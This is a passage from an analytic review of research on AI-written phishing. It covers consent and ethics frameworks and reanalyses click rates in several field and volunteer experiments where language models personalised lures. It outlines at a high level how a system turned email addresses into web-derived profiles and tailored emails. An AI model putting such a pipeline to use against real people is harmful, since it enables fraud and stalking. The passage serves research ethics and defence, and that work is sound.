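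According to the same post, Finn and Jakobsson wrongly treated consent as all or nothing. People will probably behave differently if they know that researchers will watch them for the next hour, but may not if the period is a year. Researchers could measure how quickly the effect fades. They could also accept a conservative estimate, since even a low click rate might persuade policymakers that phishing is a serious problem.

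That last suggestion works less well for uplift, which compares two rates. Suppose that without a warning, 10 percent of people would click on a generic lure and 20 percent on a tailored one. If a warning mainly helped people spot the generic lure, the rates might fall to 4 and 16 percent. Both rates would be conservative, but the risk ratio would double from 2 to 4, and the risk difference would grow from 10 to 12 percentage points. Researchers could test for this by warning a random half of each group, although the other half would still be taking part without notice.

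### How students reacted at Indiana

Jakobsson had also worked on the Indiana experiment, in which students received lures that seemed to come from their friends. The university's ethics committee had waived consent. Afterwards, the researchers told the students what had happened and set up a blog where they could comment anonymously.

Some students called the experiment unethical, illegal or useless, and wanted the university to dismiss or prosecute the researchers. Others supported it. Many students wrongly believed that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. Jagatic and colleagues counted 30 complaints to the campus support centre, equal to 1.7 percent of participants, including the friends whose names appeared on the lures as participants. Seven participants asked the researchers to remove their data.

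The students were angry about real decisions, including the use of friends' names without permission. Finn and Jakobsson could point out that the anger came after the debriefing, but the students couldn't have objected to decisions they didn't know about. The number of complaints probably understates how many people were embarrassed. Nobody who posted on the blog admitted falling for the lure, although most of the students who got one from a "friend" had.

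### Principles for computer research

Researchers now often justify phishing experiments by citing *The Menlo Report* (2012), an ethical framework for computer and information security research published by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to biomedical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth. For a phishing study, they mean roughly the following:

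| Principle | What it requires of the researchers |
|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide whether to take part, and consider others whom the study affects, such as a colleague whose name appears on a lure |
| Beneficence | Keep harm low and make sure the likely benefits justify it |
| Justice | Don't test people merely because they are easy to reach or unable to refuse |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, and be open and accountable about the methods |

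The principles can conflict, and nobody enforces them. EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, objected during the public consultation that the principles were non-binding and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow existing privacy laws instead.

Czybik and colleagues cite the principle of beneficence to justify testing staff without consent in their German field experiment. They argue that the study added little risk, because staff would have received generic phishing emails anyway and the researchers checked every personalised one. This is a good defence of the generic emails but a weaker one of the personalised emails, because the university's usual training would not have involved searching the web for information about thousands of employees.

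European privacy law constrained that part of the study, which needed approval from the data protection officers of two institutions. The rules differ between countries. Salah El-Din's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research* discusses the UK's restrictions on covert phishing studies. A design that an American ethics board accepts may therefore be unlawful elsewhere.

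### Four ways of handling consent

Four recent studies of AI-written phishing gave participants very different amounts of information and choice:

| Study | Who reviewed it | Consent and advance information | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university | Management, an elected staff council and data protection officers; there was no ethics board | No consent; staff knew that an exercise was coming | A page for people who clicked, and a message to everyone |
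| San Antonio | The ethics board found it outside its remit; a university committee vetted the emails | No consent; exercises took place every month | A warning page for people who entered data |
| Harvard-led experiment | Ethics board | Volunteers agreed to "targeted marketing emails" | A full debriefing |
| Brigham Young survey | Ethics board | Volunteers knew that all the messages were simulated phishing | None needed |

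Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wanted participants' representatives to check the risks, and the German arrangement comes closest to this. The staff council, which employees elect, approved the exercise and agreed that nobody could opt out. This gave Czybik and colleagues a much broader sample than volunteers would have.

A week before the first lure, staff received a briefing with links to training materials and instructions to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. This warning may have lowered the click rate, since people in the Dutch ministry experiment clicked more when they had no such warning. It could also have biased the comparison between tailored and generic lures in either direction. Because staff had been told to delete suspicious emails, the researchers could have learned little from a low report rate.

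The staff council also insisted that nobody should be able to connect a click to a person, so that managers could not retaliate. As a result, employees could not withdraw after the exercise, because the researchers could not tell whose data to remove. Czybik and colleagues put anonymity first, but they describe this as one possible compromise, not a template. Anonymity also prevents anyone from checking whether the employees with the most accurate profiles were the ones who clicked.

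At San Antonio, the ethics board decided that the project did not meet the regulatory criteria for its oversight. That decision concerned the board's authority and does not show that the study was harmless. Bethany and colleagues instead relied on the security team's existing process, which requires approval of the emails from a committee of more than eight people from departments such as legal affairs, human resources and research integrity. The committee could recognise many problems, but it represented the university's offices, whereas the German council represented the staff.

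This arrangement produced the most realistic test of the four. Almost the entire workforce took part, and even the help desk did not know when the lures would arrive, so its staff had to handle the calls as if the attack were real. The security team gave the researchers only anonymised results, but it knew who had entered data and could send those employees a questionnaire, which would have been impossible under the German rules. But the committee's changes may have blurred the comparison between the two writers.

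In their Harvard-led experiment, Heiding and colleagues asked participants for partial consent. They recruited people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity, and did not mention phishing, tracked links or false sender addresses until the debriefing. Because participants had agreed to answer questions, the researchers could ask them why they had or had not clicked.

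People who sign up for targeted marketing emails expect emails about their interests from senders they don't know. They might click on a well-tailored lure because it looks like part of the study, even if they would otherwise have ignored it. This would raise the click rate for tailored emails more than for control emails, and so exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

In the Brigham Young survey, Francia and colleagues did not deceive participants, which let them use real coworkers' names but meant they could not measure actual clicking. The survey's opening questions about phishing may also have put people on their guard. The researchers left out genuine work emails because collecting them could have raised privacy problems.

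### Evidence of harm

How an organisation treats people who click seems to matter. CREST summarises a laboratory experiment that imitated what happens to employees after they click on a simulated lure. Some participants saw a brief training message, others had to take a mandatory course, and others lost part of their payment. All three measures improved behaviour compared with a control group, and the brief message did so without the drawbacks of the other two. Participants considered the course and the penalty relatively unfair, and both seemed to increase anxiety. The course also reduced productivity in the short term.

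This is evidence that a simulation need not harm people's wellbeing. But laboratory participants risk only a small payment, while many employees have to face a manager or worry about their jobs. In a survey of how organisations respond to security mistakes in general, CREST found that 63 percent informed the employee's line manager, 42 percent used disciplinary measures and 15 percent named and shamed people.

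Field studies can examine those pressures directly. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) is a case study of how a simulated phishing campaign affected employees' perceptions, stress and self-efficacy, which here means confidence in their own ability to deal with phishing. Self-efficacy is worth measuring separately from stress because someone may get over the embarrassment of clicking but still believe they can't tell a real email from a fake one.

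Field studies of harm can be biased because they depend on people agreeing to answer questions afterwards. Czybik and colleagues, who mention *Simulated Stress* among earlier studies with voluntary follow-ups, report that only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed their own survey. Such surveys will underestimate the harm if the angriest or most ashamed employees are the least likely to respond, and overestimate it if people respond mainly to complain.

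The same problem makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret. Heiding and colleagues say that none of their 101 participants criticised the study and that several thanked them. But the participants were volunteers, and a friendly debriefing stressed that there was nothing wrong with clicking. At San Antonio, some of the employees who answered the questionnaire appreciated the exercise, while others called it useless or a waste of time.

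The consequences at San Antonio were also closer to the mandatory course in CREST's experiment than to the brief message. Employees who entered data had two weeks to complete additional training. They got reminders, and their manager got an email if they still hadn't finished. At the German university, people who clicked saw a page of advice, and nobody could identify them. Going by CREST's results, the German approach was less likely to cause anxiety, even though the researchers there collected far more information about the staff.

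### What language models add

Researchers have to investigate people to write personalised lures. Czybik and colleagues found public information about 4,010 of the university's 7,741 employees and used language models to process about 20,000 web pages. Each fact was already public, but a summary of someone's job, interests and contacts can be more useful to a stalker or fraudster than the same facts scattered across several websites. The researchers kept the profiles on their own servers and promised to delete them after the study.

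Running the models locally also kept staff data away from outside companies. Heiding and colleagues used commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Francia and colleagues also used OpenAI's service, and note that the company may keep text for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Participants in their survey knew that the researchers would use this service. People in covert studies can't agree to this beforehand, so the case for local processing is stronger in those studies.

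A model can also write something that no researcher would approve. Czybik and colleagues read all the emails before sending them and removed four that they suspected were based on invented information. That is about one in every 800 personalised lures, so removing them can hardly have changed the click rate. But Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check even an email that required no changes, and at that speed, checking the German study's 3,310 automated lures would take about 55 hours.

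Heiding and colleagues did not edit the emails in their fully automated group, because they wanted to test the system without human help. Researchers can keep that test and still protect people by letting a reviewer block harmful emails but not improve weak ones. They should apply the same rule to human-written emails and report how many emails the reviewer blocked.

In 4 percent of the cases that Heiding and colleagues assessed, the system had gathered information about the wrong person. An email based on such a profile could reveal facts about a stranger who doesn't know about the experiment, and a reviewer who checks only for offensive language would miss the mistake.

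Impersonating a real colleague also affects that colleague. The San Antonio lures that appeared to come from supervisors tested a realistic attack, but used the supervisors' authority to deceive their own staff. A supervisor may have to answer confused replies, or staff may be slower to respond to the next genuine request. Czybik and colleagues avoided this by inventing all the senders, although an attacker who impersonated real colleagues might have fooled more people. Francia and colleagues treated coworkers' names as personal information about third parties and asked participants to give first names only.

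Researchers have to decide what to publish. Czybik and colleagues published their prompts, the instructions they gave the models, but withheld the program that turns an email address into a lure. They offer it to security institutions and academic collaborators on request, after an ethical review. Heiding and colleagues withheld both their program and their prompts. Francia and colleagues published a prompt with placeholders and planned to release their analysis code and anonymised ratings, but not the emails.

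Withholding a program protects people only if it is hard to rebuild. Czybik and colleagues argue that similar attacks would take notable effort without their code, but they also call their method straightforward to implement. Keeping the code private may therefore stop only the least capable attackers. It also makes the study harder to repeat. But researchers can still publish the counts for each type of lure, the rules for excluding data and independent ratings of the lures, none of which would help an attacker.

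### Decisions for an ethics application

1. **Does the question require real behaviour?** A disclosed survey is enough to learn which details people find convincing. Researchers need deception only if they want to know how many people will act.
2. **Could people consent in advance without knowing the date?** Oregon State University encourages researchers to consider prospective consent where appropriate. For example, employees could agree to receive test emails at some point in the next year.
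3. **If not, does the study meet every condition for a waiver?** The application should explain how consent or a warning would affect the comparison between lures, as well as the overall click rate.
4. **Who will represent the recipients?** An elected staff council is a good choice. Where none exists, the researchers can ask employees to choose someone who will see the lures and can stop the study.
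5. **What will happen to people who click?** The employer should agree in writing not to punish them or give their names to managers. If it refuses, the researchers should run the study elsewhere.
6. **What may the profiles contain?** The application should list the permitted sources, exclude subjects such as health and family, and state where the models will run and when the researchers will delete the data.
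7. **Whose names will appear as senders?** Invented senders are safest. If the study depends on real ones, those people should give permission first.
8. **Who will check the lures, and what would stop the study?** Reasons to stop could include a genuine attack in the same week or a report of serious distress.
9. **How will people learn the truth and withdraw?** If anonymity rules out withdrawal afterwards, the researchers should offer a way to opt out before the first email.
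10. **What will the researchers publish?** They should decide this before they see the results, along with who may request the remaining material and who will judge those requests.

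## Reading the largest field experiment on automated personalisation

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest field experiment so far on whether language models can personalise phishing without human help. They sent simulated phishing messages to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and concluded that personalisation by language models "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. They presented the experiment at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

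The effect looks smaller in the study's own counts. Among employees whom the system could find online, the model's personalised lures got about 1.8 times as many clicks per delivered email as generic lures. The larger figure comes mainly from comparing these employees with colleagues who had no web presence and clicked less on lures of any kind.

### From an email address to a lure

The system started with only an employee's email address. It searched the web for the address and downloaded the text of the first five results. It read only pages that open without a login, so it missed most of what people share on sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook.

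One language model then picked out the passages about the owner of the address, and a second combined them into a public profile. The system gave more weight to pages that contained the address, because these were more likely to be about the right person, but it still confused people with similar names in some profiles.

A third model chose a sender from a list of invented people at outside organisations, such as a conference or a training programme, and a specially trained version of that model wrote the email. Because the senders and most of the profiles were academic, the emails were mainly about conferences, seminars and possible collaborations. All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

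The search found information about 4,010 employees and nothing about the other 3,731. Czybik and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 to receive lures from a human researcher. They sorted the rest into three roughly equal groups by the length of their profiles, and randomly chose 200 from each group to receive generic lures. Everyone else with a profile got a personalised lure from the model:

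| Lure | Sent to people found online | Sent to people not found online |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the model | 3,310 | 0 |
| Personalised by the researcher | 100 | 0 |
| Generic, written by a model | 300 | 1,865 |
| Generic, written by a person | 300 | 1,866 |

For each recipient, the researcher spent five minutes reading the five web pages and two minutes writing. The model and the researcher chose from the same invented senders, which kept their topics similar.

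After the advance briefing, the lures went out during working hours over two weeks, bypassing the university's spam filter.

### Where the figure of 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues report these main results:

| Lure | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by the researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
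| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The first rate, 10.0 percent, is a share of emails sent, while the other three are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the model's rate is 10.4 percent, so the inconsistency makes its personalised lures look slightly less effective than they were.

Czybik and colleagues also say that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. This figure does not describe the model alone, because it includes the researcher's emails:

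all personalised lures: (330 + 24) ÷ (3,177 + 99) = 10.8%

all generic lures: (65 + 79) ÷ (1,735 + 1,918) = 3.9%

Dividing the unrounded rates gives a ratio of 2.74. Without the researcher's emails, it falls to 2.64. Those emails were very successful, but there were too few of them to change the average much.

At one point, the paper describes 2.74 as the increase an attacker could achieve among "users with public information". But the system could find no public information about 86 percent of the people who were sent generic lures, so 2.74 doesn't describe the increase among users with public information either.

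*AI Goes Phishing*, the press statement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, says in its introduction that AI-generated phishing is "three times as effective" as generic phishing, then gives a factor of 2.4. The statement doesn't explain its calculation, but dividing the reported 10.0 percent by the 4.1 percent for the human-written generic lure gives 2.4.

The conference version of the paper has the same headline figures as the authors' own copy, including the 2.74. The authors' copy also breaks down the counts by profile length and web presence, which allows a better comparison.

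### Comparing people who were equally easy to find

People with a web presence were more likely to click even when the lure used no information about them. The generic lures show this, because both kinds of employee received them:

| Generic lure | Found online | Not found online |
|---|---|---|
| Model's survey invitation | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Human-written password reset | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |
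| Both | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Overall, people with a web presence clicked on generic lures 1.6 times as often as people without one. Part of the reason may be that some people in the second group rarely used their university email, so they were less likely to see the lures. The mail system delivered fewer emails to that group, which suggests that more of its addresses were out of date.

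A fair estimate of the benefit of personalisation should therefore leave out people without a web presence. The generic lures sent to people with profiles make this possible, but Czybik and colleagues did not use them as the baseline for their headline result.

The comparisons below are not in the paper. They use its counts of delivered emails and set the model's personalised lures, at 330 clicks from 3,177 emails (10.4%), against the generic lures sent to people with a web presence:

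| Baseline | Click rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's generic lure | 6.8% | 3.6 points | 1.52 | 0.96–2.41 |
| Human-written generic lure | 4.9% | 5.4 points | 2.10 | 1.25–3.53 |
| Both generic lures | 5.9% | 4.5 points | 1.78 | 1.25–2.52 |

Personalised emails drew 4.5 more clicks per 100 than the two generic lures pooled, or about one extra click for every 22 emails. The difference has a z-score of 3.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the ratio of click rates is well below 2.74, and the top of its confidence interval is also below that figure.

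The gain across the whole workforce would be smaller, because the system had no information for personalising lures to nearly half of the employees. If an attacker sent personalised lures to everyone with a web presence and generic ones to everyone else, the overall click rate would rise from about 4.8 to 7.1 percent, a ratio of 1.5, assuming the rates above and equal delivery.

### The closest comparison is borderline

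The model's own generic lure is the most useful baseline for isolating personalisation, because language models wrote the emails in both groups. It also gives the least certain result. The usual test for whether two rates differ begins by assuming that they are the same, so it pools the groups to estimate a shared click rate:

shared click rate = (330 + 18) ÷ (3,177 + 264) ≈ 10.1%

standard error = √(0.101 × 0.899 × (1 ÷ 3,177 + 1 ÷ 264)) ≈ 0.0193, or 1.93 points

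z = 3.57 ÷ 1.93 ≈ 1.85

If personalisation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5 percent of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5 percent threshold. Estimating the variation in each group separately, as in the San Antonio calculation, gives a z-score of 2.17 instead. The two methods usually agree closely, but they differ here because one group had only 18 clicks.

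The result also depends on the denominator. Per email sent, the click rate was 10.0 percent for the model's personalised lures and 6.0 percent for its generic lure, and the pooled test gives a z-score of 2.23. These calculations all use the same 348 clicks but fall on both sides of the significance threshold, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on that threshold.

It isn't clear which denominator is right, because the lures did not arrive equally often. Czybik and colleagues randomly assigned people without a web presence to receive either a human-written or a model-written generic lure, but the mail system delivered 87.6 percent of the human-written lures and only 78.9 percent of the model's. Random groups of nearly 1,900 people should contain almost the same share of dead addresses, so something about the emails or how they were sent probably caused the gap.

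The choice of denominator barely changes the comparison with both generic lures, where the ratio is 1.87 per email sent and 1.78 per email delivered.

Larger generic groups would have made the result much more precise. An experiment needs about 960 people in each group to detect a difference between 6.8 and 10.4 percent with 80 percent power. After setting aside 100 people for the researcher's lures, Czybik and colleagues had 3,910 people with a web presence. They sent the model's personalised lures to 3,310 of them and each of the two generic lures to only 300. An equal split would have put about 1,300 people in each of the three groups.

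The personalised and generic lures also used different pretexts, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Most of the personalised ones offered something connected with academic work, while the generic ones asked people to complete a survey or change a password. Some of the extra clicks may have come from people who would have been just as interested in an invitation with no personal details. Czybik and colleagues could have tested this by sending one well-chosen conference invitation, unchanged, to a random group of academics.

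### Why longer profiles brought fewer clicks

The people with the longest profiles were about half as likely to click on the model's personalised lures as everyone else who received them. Czybik and colleagues measured length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The ratios in this table are again calculated from their counts:

| Profile length | Personalised by the model | Both generic lures | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
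|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 | 1.2–4.3 |
| 477 to 656 tokens | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 | 1.0–3.2 |
| More than 656 tokens | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 | 0.6–2.2 |

In the group with the longest profiles, personalised lures did hardly any better than generic ones. The fall in clicks on personalised lures from about 12 to 6 percent is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in the benefit of personalisation is less certain because it depends on a few clicks in the generic groups. If personalisation helped equally in both groups, a gap as large as that between the ratios 2.3 and 1.2 would still arise by chance about 13 percent of the time.

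Czybik and colleagues think the model made poor use of long profiles. When they compared the wording at each stage, the longest profiles were the least similar to the web text behind them. The emails based on long profiles also shared less wording with those profiles. The 15 most frequent words in the profile and in the email hardly overlapped in 70 percent of cases for long profiles, compared with 65 percent for short profiles and 62 percent for medium ones. In their view, a short profile forced the model to stick to a few concrete facts, while a long one led it to write more vaguely.

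That is plausible, but the measurements are weak evidence for it. The typical email reused almost the same share of the profile's words whether the profile was short or medium (18 percent) or long (17 percent). An email's length is also limited, so it will tend to reuse a smaller share of a longer profile even if it is just as personal. And medium profiles were much less similar to their web sources than short ones, yet the lures based on them got nearly as many clicks.

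The recipients may also have differed. People with long profiles may be senior academics who receive many conference invitations and ignore most of them. People with long profiles clicked on generic lures about as often as others with a web presence, so there is no clear sign that they were more careful in general. But they might still have been tired of the kind of email the model tended to write.

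Long profiles may also have contained more mistakes. A profile that combines details of two people with similar names is longer than an accurate profile of either. Czybik and colleagues don't report error rates by profile length, so we can't tell how often this happened.

In the survey by Francia and colleagues, more information made people more likely to say they would click, which seems to contradict the Braunschweig result. But the survey used facts that participants had supplied and compared answers from the same person, whereas the Braunschweig experiment used whatever the system found and compared different people. More information may therefore help when it is accurate and relevant, even if a long profile compiled by small models does not.

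*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis from Utrecht University, found a pattern closer to the one in Braunschweig. It describes simulated phishing emails at a professional services company that drew on information about employees' demographics and jobs. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may sometimes make people suspicious.

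Researchers could test these explanations by randomly varying how much of a profile the model sees. For example, for people with long profiles, they could base half the lures on the full text and half on its three most reliable facts. If the lures based on three facts got more clicks, the problem would lie in how the model handled the information. If both kinds did equally badly, the recipients would be the more likely explanation.

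### How far ahead the human was

Of the 99 people who received the researcher's lures, 24 clicked. That is 24.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 17 to 34 percent. Even the bottom of that range is higher than the model's 10.4 percent. The researcher's click rate per delivered email was 2.3 times the model's, with an interval from 1.6 to 3.4.

The same lures did about four times as well as the generic ones sent to people with a web presence. Tailoring therefore worked much better when an expert did it. But the interval covers only chance differences between recipients. All the emails came from one researcher, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

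The researcher could read the web pages directly and notice which detail mattered. The model that wrote the emails was given only profiles, which other small models had summarised from those pages, so it couldn't recover anything they had missed or correct their mistakes. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model wrote poorly. After reading the emails, Czybik and colleagues concluded that the quality of the profiles was the main limitation. They could have checked this by asking the researcher to write some emails from the same profiles.

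### Whether the results are a lower bound

Czybik and colleagues argue that a real attacker would probably do better than their system, because they used weak models, warned staff in advance, and tested people who regularly receive phishing training. They conclude that click rates and the effect of personalisation are both likely to be greater elsewhere. The evidence for higher click rates is better than the evidence for a larger effect of personalisation.

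The weakness of the models supports both. A stronger model could find the right person more reliably and choose a more relevant topic, which would help personalised lures more than generic ones. In the much smaller experiment by Heiding and colleagues, automated emails did as well as those from human experts. The Utrecht thesis found no significant difference between GPT-4o and its smaller, cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini, but that experiment gave the models the employees' details, so it didn't test whether a better model does better research. The two findings are compatible if research is where small models are worse.

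The advance warning probably lowered the click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite the Dutch ministry experiment by Baillon and colleagues, in which about a third of staff who had received no information emails about phishing clicked. The rate was 7 percentage points lower among staff who had received three such emails over the previous weeks. These emails explained how to recognise phishing but did not announce a test, so the Braunschweig briefing could have had a larger or smaller effect.

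The Dutch result provides little evidence about the benefit of personalisation, because everyone in the final test received the same generic lure. If the Braunschweig briefing prevented 7 clicks per 100 emails for every kind of lure, then without it the click rates among people with a web presence would have been about 17.4 percent for the model's personalised lures and 12.9 percent for generic ones. The difference would still be 4.5 points, but the ratio would fall from 1.8 to less than 1.4. If the briefing instead cut all click rates by the same proportion, the ratio would not change.

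Earlier training could have exaggerated the benefit of personalisation. The human-written generic lure closely resembled messages from previous exercises, so some staff may have recognised it. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees had become better at spotting such templates. An organisation without this training might see more clicks on both personalised and generic lures, but a smaller ratio between them.

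Each generic group also received only one template, and a better one could have raised the baseline. In two exercises at the same university in 2024, 5.3 percent of academic staff clicked on a password lure for Microsoft's webmail, and 7.0 percent of other staff clicked on one for the video meeting service Webex. The personalised lures' 10.4 percent is about twice the webmail rate but only one and a half times the Webex rate. Neither rate is a proper baseline, because the year and the recipients differed from those in the experiment, but both show how easily the choice of template could change the ratio.

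Letting the lures past the spam filter counts against the authors' argument, because a real attacker would have no such help. It may have made little difference to the click rates, since the university's filter caught almost none of the emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it separately. But they tested only one filter, and the emails came from a newly built research system that no security company had yet had a reason to block.

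A current model could therefore probably exceed the 10.4 percent against people who had received no warning, provided that its emails reached them. The case for treating the ratio of 1.8 as a minimum is much weaker, because a stronger generic lure or an untrained workforce could reduce it even as more attacks succeeded.

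## Reading the small experiments with recruited volunteers

In the German field experiment, about 10 percent of employees clicked on lures that a language model had personalised. A much more widely quoted click rate for AI-written phishing, 54 percent, comes from a 2024 experiment in which Heiding and colleagues emailed 101 volunteers. That rate is 14 clicks from 26 people. The sample is large enough to show that the automated emails drew more clicks than the control email, but far too small to show that they were as good as an expert's.

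### What 101 people can show

The volunteers were students and other people connected with universities. A spreadsheet function randomly divided them into four groups. Heiding and colleagues report click rates, which correspond to these counts:

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
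| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35–71% |
| Automated, with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37–73% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed "on par" with the experts'. The two rates are almost identical, but the difference between them is very uncertain:

standard error = √(0.538 × 0.462 ÷ 26 + 0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.141, or 14.1 points

The 95 percent confidence interval extends about 28 points on either side of the measured difference. The experts' email could therefore have been much better than the model's, or much worse. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 190 people per group.

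Including the group whose emails could be edited hardly makes the comparison with the experts more precise. Two of the researchers could correct those emails before sending them. They changed the text of 48 percent, but three-quarters of the changes were minor, such as replacing a word. If we treat both groups as recipients of the model's emails, 28 of 51 people clicked, and the interval for the comparison still extends 24 percentage points each way.

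The gap between the automated emails and the control is much clearer, at 42 points with an interval from about 20 to 65. An exact test, which suits small samples, gives a probability of about 0.3 percent that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The risk ratio is 4.7, or 4.5 if calculated from the rounded rates, with an interval from 1.5 to 14. The model's emails almost certainly did better than the control, but the experiment gives only a very rough estimate of how many times better.

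### What the emails offered

Heiding and colleagues made the control email from spam in their own inboxes, which they edited until all the email programs they tested accepted it. It invited researchers in any field to a $320 workshop, and the team had expected fewer than 5 percent of people to click.

The control email may also have had an unintended handicap. The 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reproduces it with a workshop start date of February 1, 2024, while the experts' email has an application deadline in November 2024. If the volunteers received that version of the control email in the same weeks as the other emails, it advertised a workshop that had finished months earlier.

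The experts were the paper's authors, including Arun Vishwanath, who wrote the V-Triad rules for designing phishing emails. They wrote one email and sent it to everyone in the group. It offered positions as research assistants and appeared to come from a researcher at a well-known university. Only the recipient's name was personalized, but the generic lure was very well suited to a university audience.

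The model wrote each person a different email, using details such as recent projects and collaborators. The paper's example also invites the recipient to join a research project. A single email without such details therefore did about as well as tailored ones with a similar offer. This suggests that much of the gap from the control came from offering people something they wanted instead of asking them to pay for a workshop.

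The volunteers' own explanations suggest that personalising the emails had some effect. In each of the two groups that received the model's emails, about 40 percent of the answers mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group and none in the control group. But the researchers classified these answers by discussing them together, so there is no check on whether independent readers would have classified them the same way.

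Tailoring may matter more with other audiences. Heiding and colleagues plausibly argue that a single email would work less well on a larger and more varied group, but they did not test this.

### How much help the model had

Volunteers gave their university and field on the sign-up form, and the automated system used these answers to start its search. This made it easy to find the right person even if the name was common. An attacker can often get the same facts from a staff page, but the German system had only an email address to start from. When an attack begins with less information, the profiles may therefore be less accurate than the 88 percent found in the volunteer experiment.

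The "fully automated" system ran without human involvement, but only after the researchers had tested several models, chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails, and refined instructions more than 2,000 characters long. Those instructions included persuasion techniques from the V-Triad, which the human experts also used. The experiment therefore compared two ways of applying similar expertise, and a novice who asked the same model for an email might have had much less success.

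The click rates may understate the model's advantage. In pilot tests, email filters blocked several candidates for the control email but none of the model's emails. The researchers dropped the blocked candidates, so the click rates don't account for the ordinary spam that filters would block.

### The accident with the experts' links

A formatting mistake affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. The link should have covered a few words, but it continued through the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of the 11 recipients (about 73 percent) clicked.

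Heiding and colleagues compare this rate with the 54 percent for the whole expert group, which includes the same 11 people. A more informative comparison is with the other 13, who received the email as intended. Five of them (38 percent) clicked. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12 percent of the time.

If the larger link attracted clicks, perhaps because it was more noticeable, the experts' email would probably have scored closer to 38 percent without the mistake, and the model would have been about 15 points ahead. If the difference was luck, the tie remains the best estimate. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, which is another reason not to use it to rank the model against human experts.

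### Why the earlier results are ranges

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment that the same research group had run in 2023 with 112 volunteers. It reports each result as a range between two versions of the click rate, not as a confidence interval. The lower figure is the share of all recipients who clicked. The higher figure is the same share calculated without "inactive" people, who neither clicked nor answered a survey afterwards.

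Dividing the lower figure by the higher one gives the share of each group that counted as active:

| Email | Clicked, all recipients | Clicked, active only | Implied active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 68% |
| V-Triad, written by people | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 53% |

The researchers reasonably wanted to exclude people who rarely check their email, since such people never had a chance to fall for the lure. But they counted everyone who clicked as active, and counted people who didn't click only if they answered the survey. Suppose 20 people read an email, 10 click, and 5 of the other 10 answer the survey. The true click rate among readers is 50 percent, but the rate among "active" participants is 10 out of 15, or 67 percent.

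The lower figures are safer for comparing the groups because they include everyone the researchers randomly assigned. They were also calculated the same way as the 54 percent in the later experiment. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers in that experiment clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so a similar adjustment would have raised its rates too.

Even the lower figures are imprecise, because each group had about 28 people. GPT-4's 11-point lead over the control has a margin of error of roughly 22 points, so the 2023 experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's lures worked better than the control. GPT-4 trailed the V-Triad email by 39 points, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

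### Better models or a different contest

In 2023, GPT-4's click rate was 39 points below that of the human-written email, and in 2024 the automated system drew level. The model's rate rose by 24 points and the human email's fell by 15, so more than a third of the change came from the human email's lower score. The preprint nonetheless presents the change as evidence that models had become much better at deception.

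The tasks also differed. In 2023, all the emails offered a Starbucks gift card, and everyone in a group got essentially the same message. GPT-4 wrote its email from a one-sentence request and did not name the recipient's university. The V-Triad email included the university's name, a logo, the recipient's name and a button. By 2024, the automated system could research each person and follow detailed instructions, while the experts' email contained no graphics.

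The conditions for the volunteers had also changed. In 2023, the researchers sent the same email again after three days to anyone who had not clicked. A footer said that the email came from the research study. The volunteers were expecting a $5 Amazon gift card for taking part, so some who read the footer may have mistaken the Starbucks offer for their reward.

The 2023 email that combined GPT-4 with the V-Triad is a closer match for the 2024 system, since both used the model and the rules. That email's click rate was 43 percent among all recipients. The 2024 system's rate of 54 percent is only 11 points higher, with an interval of about 26 points either way.

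The evidence of progress in automation is better. In 2023, people had to try several requests, choose a version and add a logo to make the combined email. A year later, the system researched each person and wrote a suitable email on its own. That is a substantial change for an attacker, even if the emails were no more persuasive.

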